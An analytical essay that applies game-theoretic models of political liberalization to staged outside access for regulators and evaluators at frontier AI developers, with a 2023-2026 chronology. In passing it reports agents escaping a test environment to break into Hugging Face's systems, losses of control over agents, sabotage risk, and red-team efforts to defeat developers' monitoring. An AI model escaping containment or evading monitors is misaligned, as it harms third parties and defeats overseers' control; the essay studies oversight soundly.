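# Staged Access for Regulators and Auditors to Frontier AI Developers When Neither Side Knows the Other's Intentions

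## What staged access is and what each side does not know

Staged access is outside inspection that an AI developer grants in steps, where each step depends on how the earlier ones went. The developers are the few companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law requires a developer to admit outside evaluators, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Even so, outsiders have been testing unreleased models since 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of them work inside the companies.

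Neither side knows what the other wants from staged access. The developer can't tell what a government will do with bad news, and the government can't tell whether the developer granted access to hear bad news or to keep the government away.

The same phrase also describes releasing a model to some users before others. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank that can use a powerful AI model to find and repair holes in its software before an attack begins, and asks how long that head start should last and how much liability for harm should go with it. Inspection is more sensitive than this because the bank learns about its own software, while a developer under inspection gives someone else information that could be used against it.

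### The parties

An inspector is any outside body with access to a developer. Some inspectors are regulators, meaning government bodies that can compel or punish a developer, or pass findings to a body that can. A state attorney general is a regulator. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, is a less obvious example. It does not issue fines, but it is part of a government that could act on what it learns.

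Evaluators (also called auditors or assessors) are private organisations that examine a developer but cannot themselves punish it. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, comes up most often. Evaluators have mostly tested models, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want them to do much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims, its systems and its practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

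The developer's staff are a separate party. They can explain what a log entry means or mention an incident that nobody wrote down, but their employer can dismiss them for it. Rival developers stand to gain if secrets leak. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Rivals can also see what happens to the developer that grants the most access. The public, including users, investors and insurers, mostly sees only what the developer and the inspector publish.

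### How deep access goes

Depth of access is how much an inspector may see and do, including which models, records and staff they can reach, for how long, and what they may publish. Charnock and colleagues divide the technical part into access to the model, information about the model, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the evaluator all the internals and lets them retrain the model. The main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives, which are dangerous capabilities that evaluators miss.

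The time evaluators get is an easily overlooked part of access. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment. According to the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Outside reviewers can get access to records and staff, as METR did in 2025 when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An arrangement can also give reviewers extensive access but limited freedom to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it could read the model's raw reasoning, which few outsiders can do, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the results.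 Redaction, the removal of material from an inspector's report before publication, is less restrictive than a veto but more restrictive than free publication.

Anthropic has arrangements at both ends of the range. At the shallow end, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, SecureBio does narrow reviews for the company and needs its permission to publish. Six METR researchers have deep access, with Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. They publish without permission, subject to redaction of a few categories such as customer data.

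Tiers like these amount to staged access only if an inspector's move from one to the next depends on what happened before. METR's history with Anthropic looks like such a case. METR lists the review of October 2025, then a three-week attempt to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, which it published in March 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that employee-level access followed on 15 October 2026. That Anthropic made each step conditional on the one before is an inference from the order of events.

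### What a party wants and what it can do

Each side may be unsure of the other's preferences and of its capacity, such as an inspector's ability to detect problems, a developer's ability to conceal or repair them, or a regulator's ability to punish. People easily confuse the two kinds of uncertainty, because a developer that is hiding a problem can look the same from outside as one that hasn't noticed it, sometimes for quite a while.

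A sincere developer grants access to find and fix problems, while a cosmetic one grants it to forestall regulation, and outsiders may not know which kind they are dealing with. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that six companies signed in September. To him this looked like a retreat, though he hoped he was wrong. The same facts would also fit a sincere company that prefers to start with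 a pilot.

A developer may be sincere and still not know what its own systems are doing. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and had found several new vulnerabilities. An inspector who receives clean records from a monitor like that can't tell whether nothing happened or the monitor missed it. Inspectors also can't yet rule out deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and they think the highest, the only one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, isn't achievable yet.

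The developer does not know what the regulator wants. A restrained regulator will use findings only as agreed if it believes the developer is sincere, while a punitive one will exploit whatever it sees. OpenAI told the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and his complaint cites those self-reported cases, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab has, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

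To OpenAI, California's lawsuit might look like the act of a punitive regulator. I don't think it settles the matter. Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and even a restrained regulator who believed that might sue. It is also unclear how much OpenAI volunteered, since Bonta's office had subpoenaed it in October. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that the state's investigation also covered Anthropic.

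A developer may misjudge what an inspector can do. In July 2025 CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the holes were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. A company that had judged CAISI by its first assessment would have underestimated it. A developer also has to guess whether an inspector can keep a secret. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Penalties are just as hard to estimate. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation it proves against each defendant, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

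### How an evaluator can set off a crackdown

Admitting an evaluator carries a risk for a developer even though evaluators can't fine anyone, because officials read what they publish. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine its internal records of the attack. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, later posted that METR's investigation had revealed the scale of the incident (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). On 30 September METR published its president's written testimony to the US Senate on the incident. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From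 OpenAI*), and California sued the company.

It is hard to say how much of this METR caused, because OpenAI had itself disclosed the attack in July and California had OpenAI's own reports to work from. But the mechanism doesn't require the evaluator to be the only source. A published finding gives an official an independent source to cite, and it makes doing nothing more awkward because reporters and voters now know that the official knows. A veto over publication would not fully close this route, because under the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, outsiders may get a redacted report while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the unredacted one.

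### Three endings

When the two sides cooperate, the inspector reports the problems it finds, the developer fixes them, and access continues or deepens. By OpenAI's account, the ChatGPT Agent tests are an example.

A crackdown is government sanctions or compulsion that go beyond the agreed use of access. The California suit is the obvious candidate, but a state that promised nothing about how it would use a company's reports doesn't break an agreement by using them as the basis for a suit. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

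Closure means that a developer withdraws or narrows access, or punishes people who help inspectors. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If the researchers are right, the firings were a case of closure. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR. The November agreements, which include METR, are evidence against that, but they are little help in judging why OpenAI fired the researchers.

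An ending describes the relation between one developer and one inspector, so a company can be in two endings at once. For example, OpenAI signed with its four evaluators on the same day that California sued it.

### Types, beliefs and common knowledge

Game theorists call the private facts about a player its type. A developer's type may be sincere or cosmetic, and a regulator's may be restrained or punitive. A type can also include capacity. Assigning a whole company one type is a simplification, since the dismissed researchers and the managers who dismissed them may well have wanted different things.

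A prior belief is the probability that one side assigns to the other's type before seeing new evidence, and updating is revising that probability afterwards. Granting access is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a cosmetic developer would refuse it. In an invented example, a regulator starts out 50% confident that a developer is sincere, and 95% of sincere developers and 90% of cosmetic ones would allow a short black-box test. If the developer allows the test, the regulator's confidence rises only to about 51%. But 60% of sincere developers and only 10% of cosmetic ones would let an evaluator publish without approval. Starting from the same 50%, the regulator's confidence rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%, if the developer agrees to this, and falls to about 31% if it refuses. It doesn't fall further because 40% of sincere developers would also refuse, perhaps out of fear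 of a punitive regulator.

In an equilibrium, nobody would do better by changing only their own behaviour, and everyone's beliefs match how the others actually behave. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. For example, developers may keep information to themselves because they expect to be punished for whatever they reveal, while regulators, who only ever hear about scandals, punish whatever they learn about. Each side is responding sensibly to the other, but both may be worse off than they could be.

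A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that, and so on. If METR privately sent the same finding to three attorneys general, all three would know it, but each might still wait, thinking the other two had not heard. If METR put the finding on its website and everyone could see everyone else reading it, that doubt would go away.

The firings left this kind of gap in what employees know. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said. If that's accurate, his former colleagues all know that he is gone, but they don't know which conversations with an inspector are permitted, or what their coworkers believe is permitted.

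### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023:** OpenAI launches GPT-4, and by the account of OpenAI begins to support independent tests of early model versions before release.
- **June 2024:** Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet after tests by the UK AI Safety Institute.
- **August 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI. By then 16 companies have made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.
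- **July 2025:** CAISI tests ChatGPT Agent.
- **28 October 2025:** METR publishes its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report.
- **February to March 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI take part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- **Mid-September 2026:** Anthropic announces embedded evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm.
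- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord.
- **15 October 2026:** Anthropic announces employee-level access for METR.
- **16 November 2026:** OpenAI signs agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. California sues OpenAI.

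## How a partial opening leads to cooperation, crackdown or closure

Political scientists have studied a version of this problem in authoritarian governments. These governments sometimes loosen their control a little, for example by letting an independent union exist, to gain more support without giving up power. Some of these openings led to democracy and others to civil war or a harsher dictatorship. In chapter 2 of *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski modelled such an opening as a game between reformers inside the regime and the society outside it.

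### Przeworski's liberalization game

The game has three moves:

1. The reformers either side with the regime's hardliners, and the dictatorship goes on as before, or open.
2. If they open, society either accepts the limited freedoms on offer or organises independently and presses for more. If it accepts, the reformers get what they wanted, which is a dictatorship with broader support.
3. If society organises, the reformers either tolerate it, which leads to democracy, or repress it. Repression can succeed, leaving a narrower dictatorship, or fail and set off an insurrection.

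The reformers like the broadened dictatorship best and the old status quo second best. The outcome depends on whether they would rather tolerate an organised society or repress it, and on who knows which they prefer.

If everyone knows that the reformers would give way, society would organise after an opening, since nobody would stop it. The reformers foresee this and never open, because they prefer the status quo to democracy. If everyone knows instead that the reformers would repress and that repression would work, society would accept what they offer, so they can open safely.

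Neither case ends in repression. Przeworski argues that opening leads to repression only if someone misjudged the others. The reformers have to open because they expect society not to organise, and society has to organise because it expects the reformers to tolerate it. Agress (2001), in *De-Autocratization and Violent Outcomes*, applies the same reasoning to coups and civil wars. She argues that if each side knew how the other would respond, a regime would open only when it expected no challenge, and society would mobilise only when it expected no force.

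Misjudgement can also produce democracy. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) describes two ways Przeworski thought this could happen. Hardliners may let reformers open up the regime without realising that the reformers secretly want full democracy, or reformers may overestimate their ability to stop the process halfway by threatening force. Treisman reviewed every democratisation from 1800 to 2015 and judged that the hardliners' error probably played a part in 7 to 12% of them and the reformers' error in 8 to 12%, depending on the definition of democratisation. Mistakes of any kind by the rulers probably contributed in 67 to 85%. But he only looked at openings that ended in democracy, so his figures don't show how often the same mistakes end in repression.

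The outcome also depends on who moves first. Hermansson's *Democratization of Eastern Europe* (1992) simplifies Przeworski's account to a single choice for each side, between compromise and confrontation. The regime's favourite outcome is mutual compromise, and its worst is to compromise with an opposition that confronts it. The opposition most wants to confront a regime that compromises, and most fears open conflict. If they choose at the same time, no combination is stable, because one side always wants to switch. If the regime chooses first, it stays closed. But if the opposition chooses first, it compromises, because it knows the regime will match its choice.

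In staged access, the developer usually opens first and the regulator then decides what to do with the findings, which is the unfavourable order. A regulator that could bind itself beforehand to how it would use the findings would in effect move first. Hermansson doubted that an opposition could realistically make such an agreement, but a government agency has better tools for it than a protest movement does, such as contracts and statutes.

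### Who can repress whom

A developer that opens is in some ways like Przeworski's reformers. It hopes to gain outside approval without losing control, and it risks having the people it lets in ask for more. Its internal reasons for opening may also be similar. In an earlier working paper, *Some problems in the study of the transition to democracy*, Przeworski observed that openings had always involved some ruling groups looking for support among people the regime had excluded. A safety team that keeps losing arguments inside its company would likewise have a reason to want METR to have access.

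The analogy fails on who holds the power to punish. In Przeworski's game, the side that opens also commands the police. In staged access, the developer opens, but the regulator can issue subpoenas and go to court. OpenAI had no way to stop California from suing it. A developer can withdraw access, which removes one of the regulator's sources of information, but it can't repress the regulator.

A developer is, though, in much the same position as Przeworski's regime when it deals with evaluators and its own staff. It can end METR's access or dismiss a researcher, while the most METR can do is publish. So a developer that opens is playing two games at once, one with evaluators and staff and the other with regulators. An evaluator risks closure if it presses for more than the developer will tolerate, and the developer risks a crackdown if it overestimates what a regulator will tolerate. The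 games affect each other, because a developer that can't retaliate against a regulator may cut off the evaluator whose report the regulator read.

Inspectors also tend to want less than an opposition does. A successful opposition replaces the regime, whereas a developer that fixes everything an inspector finds usually stays in business. This should make cooperation easier than it was for Przeworski's reformers.

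A developer's willingness to grant access also depends on how much it can conceal. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) models rulers who differ in how far they can repress political action. Rulers who can repress it completely do so, while those with more moderate capacity may allow open contestation. By the same logic, a developer that could keep every incident secret would have little reason to let anyone in. OpenAI couldn't do that after July 2026, since its agents had broken into another company's systems.

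### An illustration with numbers

The payoffs and probabilities below are invented, and they only illustrate how the two sides' doubts interact. A developer chooses once whether to open. If it opens, it gains G = 4 when the regulator uses the findings as agreed and loses L = 6 in a crackdown. If it stays closed it gets 0. Write p for the chance that the regulator shows restraint. Opening is then worth 4p − 6(1 − p), which is positive only if

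p > L / (G + L) = 6 / 10 = 0.6.

So a developer that thinks restraint only slightly more likely than not stays closed.

The regulator, in turn, does not know whether the developer is sincere. For a restrained regulator, holding back is worth 3 if the developer is sincere and −2 if it is cosmetic, because the regulator has left a problem in place. Cracking down is worth 0. If the regulator believes with probability s that the developer is sincere, holding back is worth 3s − 2(1 − s), so it holds back only if s is above 0.4. A punitive regulator cracks down whatever it believes.

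Suppose the regulator starts with a belief of 0.3, which is too low for restraint, and then sees the developer open. If cosmetic developers open as readily as sincere ones, the belief stays at 0.3. If every sincere developer opens but only half of the cosmetic ones do, Bayes' rule gives

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46,

and a restrained regulator holds back. The cut-off is at about 64%. If a larger share of cosmetic developers than that would open, the regulator still doesn't believe the developer enough to hold back.

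The developer can't observe any of this reasoning by the regulator. Suppose it thinks there's a 0.8 chance that the regulator is restrained, and a 0.7 chance that a restrained regulator would be convinced. Either probability alone would exceed the developer's threshold of 0.6, but both conditions must hold, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The expected value of opening is 4 × 0.56 − 6 × 0.44 = −0.4, so the developer stays closed. The developer may be sincere, and the regulator may be restrained and ready to believe it, but they never find out.

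The same arithmetic can lead a developer to close after a successful start. A developer might put the two chances at 0.9 and 0.8. The product is 0.72, so it opens, and nothing bad happens. Then a state sues one of its rivals using the rival's own disclosures, and the developer lowers the 0.9 to 0.7. The product falls to 0.56 and the developer withdraws, although its own regulator has done nothing to it.

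This example differs from Przeworski's argument in one respect, because the developer can suffer a crackdown without having made a mistake. If it correctly puts the chance of restraint at 0.7, it is right to open, even though it will suffer a crackdown three times in ten. Treisman draws this distinction between uncertainty and error for rulers, some of whom lose a gamble that was still their best option. So a crackdown isn't evidence that the developer was foolish to open.

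Staying closed may also have a payoff below 0. If leaks, subpoenas or visible accidents mean that a closed developer loses 2 on average, it opens whenever p is above (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4, so a p of 0.56 is enough. A developer with a weak capacity to conceal therefore has more reason to open, which suggests that regulators can encourage opening by getting better at finding things out without the developer's help.

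### Costly signals

The regulator in the illustration changed its mind only because half of the cosmetic developers stayed away. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, gives a general account of what could keep them away, which he developed further in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He assumes that each side may be trustworthy, meaning that it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, or untrustworthy, and that neither can observe which the other is. They can reassure each other through costly signals, actions that an untrustworthy party would find too risky or burdensome to copy. His central result is that reassurance can work between trustworthy parties if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

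In the illustration, suppose that a cosmetic developer would lose 12 in a crackdown instead of 6, because it has more to hide. It then opens only if p is above 12 / 16 = 0.75, while a sincere developer still needs only 0.6. Let the chance that the regulator is restrained be 0.7. If only sincere developers open, a restrained regulator knows that any developer that opens is sincere, so it always holds back. That makes p equal to 0.7, which is high enough for sincere developers and too low for cosmetic ones, so nobody wants to behave differently. The developer no longer doubts that it will be believed, but it still doesn't know the regulator's type.

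A more trusted regulator learns less from the same opening. When the chance of a restrained regulator rises from 0.7 to 0.8, cosmetic developers also find it worthwhile to open, as long as the regulator would believe them. In the resulting equilibrium, about 64% of them open. This keeps the regulator's belief at exactly 0.4, where it is indifferent, and even a restrained regulator cracks down about 6% of the time. Cosmetic developers would be deterred again only if their loss from having opened exceeded 16 in a crackdown.

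Deeper access makes a sincere opening riskier to imitate. Interviews with staff, or a report that the evaluator can publish without permission, are more dangerous to a company that is hiding something than to one that isn't. But they are dangerous to sincere developers too, since trade secrets can leak and an honest company can have embarrassing logs. A useful signal has to be risky enough to deter cosmetic developers without also deterring sincere ones, and such a signal may not always exist.

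*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) reports laboratory experiments that tested Kydd's model and strongly supported the direction of the effects it predicts. This is encouraging, but the direction of an effect is easier to predict than how often people will cooperate, and laboratory subjects have much less at stake than a company facing a lawsuit.

Some costly signals don't involve opening. A developer could delay a profitable release until it has fixed a problem, which costs money but gives a punitive regulator nothing new to use. This suits a sincere developer that is too nervous to open. But a rich cosmetic developer might also pay for a short delay, so the regulator would have to judge whether the delay was a significant loss for the developer.

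Costly signals also can't eliminate every bad equilibrium. If the regulator would treat any opening as a trick, no developer opens up, so the regulator never sees evidence that would correct its view.

### When talk alone helps

Talking is much easier than opening up, and developers and governments do a lot of it. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked out when talking can make a difference. They begin with two players who can't talk and must decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A player who builds bears a cost c, and also gains μ if the other doesn't build. A player who holds back while the other builds loses d, which is more than any player's cost of building. Each player knows its own c but only the probability distribution of the other's.

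Almost everyone in this game prefers that nobody builds. The exceptions are players whose cost is below μ, who build whatever the other side does. Even if they are very rare, they can ruin things for everyone else. A player who expects the other side to build with probability p will build too if

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

In an invented example, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 0.01 and d is 2. Only 1% of players would build regardless of what the other side did. Players with slightly higher costs fear meeting one of that 1%, so they build too, which raises the share to about 3%. The same fear then leads players with still higher costs to build, and the share rises to 7%, 15%, 31%, 62% and finally 100%. Everyone builds, although 99% would have held back if they had been sure the other side would too.

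Baliga and Sjöström prove that this spiral spreads to every player if F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of players whose cost is c or lower. They call this the multiplier condition. When it holds, the only equilibrium is an arms race, however small μ is. The condition fails if players with low costs are sufficiently rare, because each step of the spiral then frightens too few players to cause the next one.

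In an inspection version, the developer decides whether to prepare for a fight, for instance by having its lawyers limit what staff write down, and the regulator decides whether to start building a case. Each would prefer that neither acted, but would be worse off if only the other did. The spiral would start with the few developers that would conceal information, and the few regulators that would prosecute, no matter what the other side did.

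The spiral needs distrust on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström note that it can't start if one player's preferences are common knowledge. In the example, revealing just one player's cost allows an equilibrium in which, about 96% of the time, neither side builds. In an inspection, a regulator whose interests everyone understood could therefore prevent the spiral without knowing anything more about the developer.

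Baliga and Sjöström then let both players send a message before choosing. The messages are non-binding and don't change the payoffs. Having peaceful players call themselves doves and aggressive ones call themselves hawks doesn't work, because a player who admits to being aggressive gives the other side a reason to arm, so aggressive players would rather lie. Baliga and Sjöström show that under this arrangement an arms race follows whatever anyone says.

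They found that a stranger arrangement does work, in which the most aggressive and the most peaceful players say "Dove" and only the moderately aggressive say "Hawk".

| Messages | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Both say "Dove" | Peaceful players hold back, and very aggressive ones build |
| Both say "Hawk" | Neither builds |
| One says "Dove", the other "Hawk" | Both build |

Peaceful players say "Dove" because they want to avoid an arms race. Very aggressive players say it because they want to arm against someone who doesn't. Moderately aggressive players care most about matching what the other side does, so they say "Hawk", which lets them be certain of matching it. Because they don't say "Dove", someone who hears it is probably dealing with a peaceful player and can risk holding back. In the example above, the chance that neither side builds is 0 without talk and about 68% with it.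 If μ falls to 0.0001, so that only one player in 10,000 would always build, the chance with talk is about 96%.

So talk alone can help a lot when nearly everyone prefers mutual restraint and committed aggressors are very rare. It doesn't help if most players would attack a side that held back, because they then have no use for coordination. Baliga and Sjöström also say that talk can't solve a problem caused by an unreliable warning system, since the parties' intentions aren't in doubt there. Similarly, even a developer's sincere promise to report every incident doesn't help with incidents that its monitoring missed.

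Talk that helps on average can still reveal little about the speaker. In this equilibrium, very aggressive and peaceful players send the same message. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler as an example of an insincere dove, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect. Similarly, OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with California's attorney general, but a company would say this whether its cooperation was sincere or cosmetic.

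A plain promise is more credible if other people act on it at their own expense. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a model in which leaders can reveal their preferences just by announcing that they intend to cooperate, because markets make costly adjustments in expectation of cooperation. Investors or insurers could play the same role for a developer if they changed their terms when it promised to admit inspectors. Their reaction would have to be large for this to work, and a promise about inspection may not matter enough to them.

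### Parties that are not unitary

All of these models treat each side as a single decision-maker, though neither a company nor a government is one. Agress complains that scholars have long accepted that regimes contain factions but still model them as one actor. She models the bargaining inside the regime separately and allows one faction to remove another in a coup. Hermansson suggests modelling the regime as hawks, doves and centrists, with the centrists deciding what happens.

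A developer may contain people who want inspectors to find problems and people who want the inspectors gone, so a regulator that puts the chance that the developer is sincere at 0.46 may be estimating the chance that the first group will control the next decision. Control can shift after access begins. The OpenAI firings may be an example, though an outsider can't easily tell a change of control from ordinary enforcement of a confidentiality policy.

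The objection is more damaging on the government side, because no regulator can promise restraint on behalf of the others. An understanding with CAISI doesn't bind California, for example. Suppose five regulators could each use a developer's disclosures against it, and each has a 0.9 chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, which is just below the developer's threshold of 0.6. The developer would stay closed even though it trusts each regulator individually.

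Regulators don't decide independently. They read the same reports and watch each other. If all five always did the same thing, the chance would stay at 0.9. But one regulator's action can also prompt others to act. Hermansson explains the growing crowds of 1989 with a threshold model, in which each person joins a protest once enough others have joined. A small drop in people's thresholds can increase the number of protesters from a handful to a majority of the population. Attorneys general may behave somewhat like this, with a few lawsuits making the next one easier to bring. A developer that judges them by how they behaved last year could be badly surprised.

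Regulators also change over time. *One man, one vote, one time?* (Blaydes and Lo, 2012) extends Przeworski's game to cover doubts about whether an opposition would stay committed to democracy after the first free election, and argues that such doubts may hinder democratisation. A developer has a similar worry that when restrained officials leave office, their successors may inherit the files without feeling bound by the understanding under which the developer shared them.

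The one-stage game is still useful, but p has to be the chance that nobody with the power to punish the developer, now or later, goes beyond the agreed use, and not just the chance that one regulator acts in good faith.

### Payoffs that nobody knows

Nobody can put an exact number, such as 6, on how much a crackdown would hurt a developer. Hermansson raises this problem about Eastern Europe, where events moved so fast that he wondered whether they could be called a game, which needs well-defined actors, options and payoffs. He answers that the game changed. At first both sides expected the opposition to lose an open conflict, and after a certain point both expected the regime to lose it. In the Social Science Research Council's *Democratization Revisited*, Przeworski likewise describes long-term processes that change the situation until a compromise suddenly becomes possible.

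The payoffs in staged access could shift in the same way. A serious accident might make it politically impossible for a regulator to hold back, or a new law might leave a developer much worse off if it stays closed.

In the illustration, the developer's decision is quite sensitive to the size of the payoffs. With G fixed at 4, a loss of 2 puts the threshold at 0.33 and a loss of 12 puts it at 0.75. A developer that puts the chance of restraint at 0.56 opens if it expects to lose less than about 5.1 in a crackdown, and stays closed otherwise. Two executives who disagreed only about the likely size of a fine could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to open, and an outsider would struggle to predict which of them was right.

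The direction of the effects is more reliable than the numbers. A cap on penalties, or a limit on who may use the findings, makes opening more attractive for any payoffs of this form. Evidence of the developer's sincerity is less dependable. At the original payoffs, a developer that puts the chance of a restrained regulator at 0.55 stays closed even if it is certain that a restrained regulator would believe it, because 0.55 × 1 is below 0.6. More evidence of its sincerity wouldn't help, since its remaining doubt is entirely about the regulator.

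## The terms on which AI companies admit outside evaluators

A developer has much more control over an outside evaluator than over a regulator, because it can't decide how a regulator will use what it finds. It can choose which evaluators to admit, decide what to show them, and limit by contract what they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such terms in the autumn of 2026.

### From reviewing a report to working inside the company

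In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible, and asked METR to check the argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. But METR couldn't verify much of what it read. Its reviewers said they had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. They also said their methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

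In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the danger of AI systems automating research and development. It published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text, and said it would revise its review again if the final changes materially affected its opinions.

Throughout, METR was responding to documents Anthropic had written. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, proposing in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access like an employee's and the right to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do this too, and the company said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

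People in the field call such evaluators "embedded". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists things they could do that an outside tester can't, such as observing a model during training, following decisions about how to build and release it, and speaking directly to staff. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

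### The October talks over publication

The companies then had to turn their pledges into contracts, and publication was a sticking point. Reuters described the negotiations in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express. According to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, three weeks after the pledges. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

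Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with decided their own methods and conclusions and what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

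A company that can redact an evaluator's report may have nearly as much control as if it had to approve the report. Details of how a company trains a model are commercially sensitive, but they may also be the best evidence of why the model misbehaves. Reuters saw one existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How restrictive such a term is depends mostly on who decides what counts as confidential.

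When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on site. They noticed gaps in the data and came back twice, for six days in total, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They said this feedback had not led them to leave out anything else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got.

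But METR and Redwood also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from calling in evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be gentle even if no contract limits what they can publish.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced METR's new access in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), along with three tiers that it was developing for evaluators in general. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes them as follows:

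- **First tier:** Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public.
- **Third tier:** Evaluators get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

An evaluator therefore gains the freedom to publish at the tier just below the one with the deepest access. If it moves up one tier at a time, Anthropic can see how it uses that freedom before showing it the most sensitive material.

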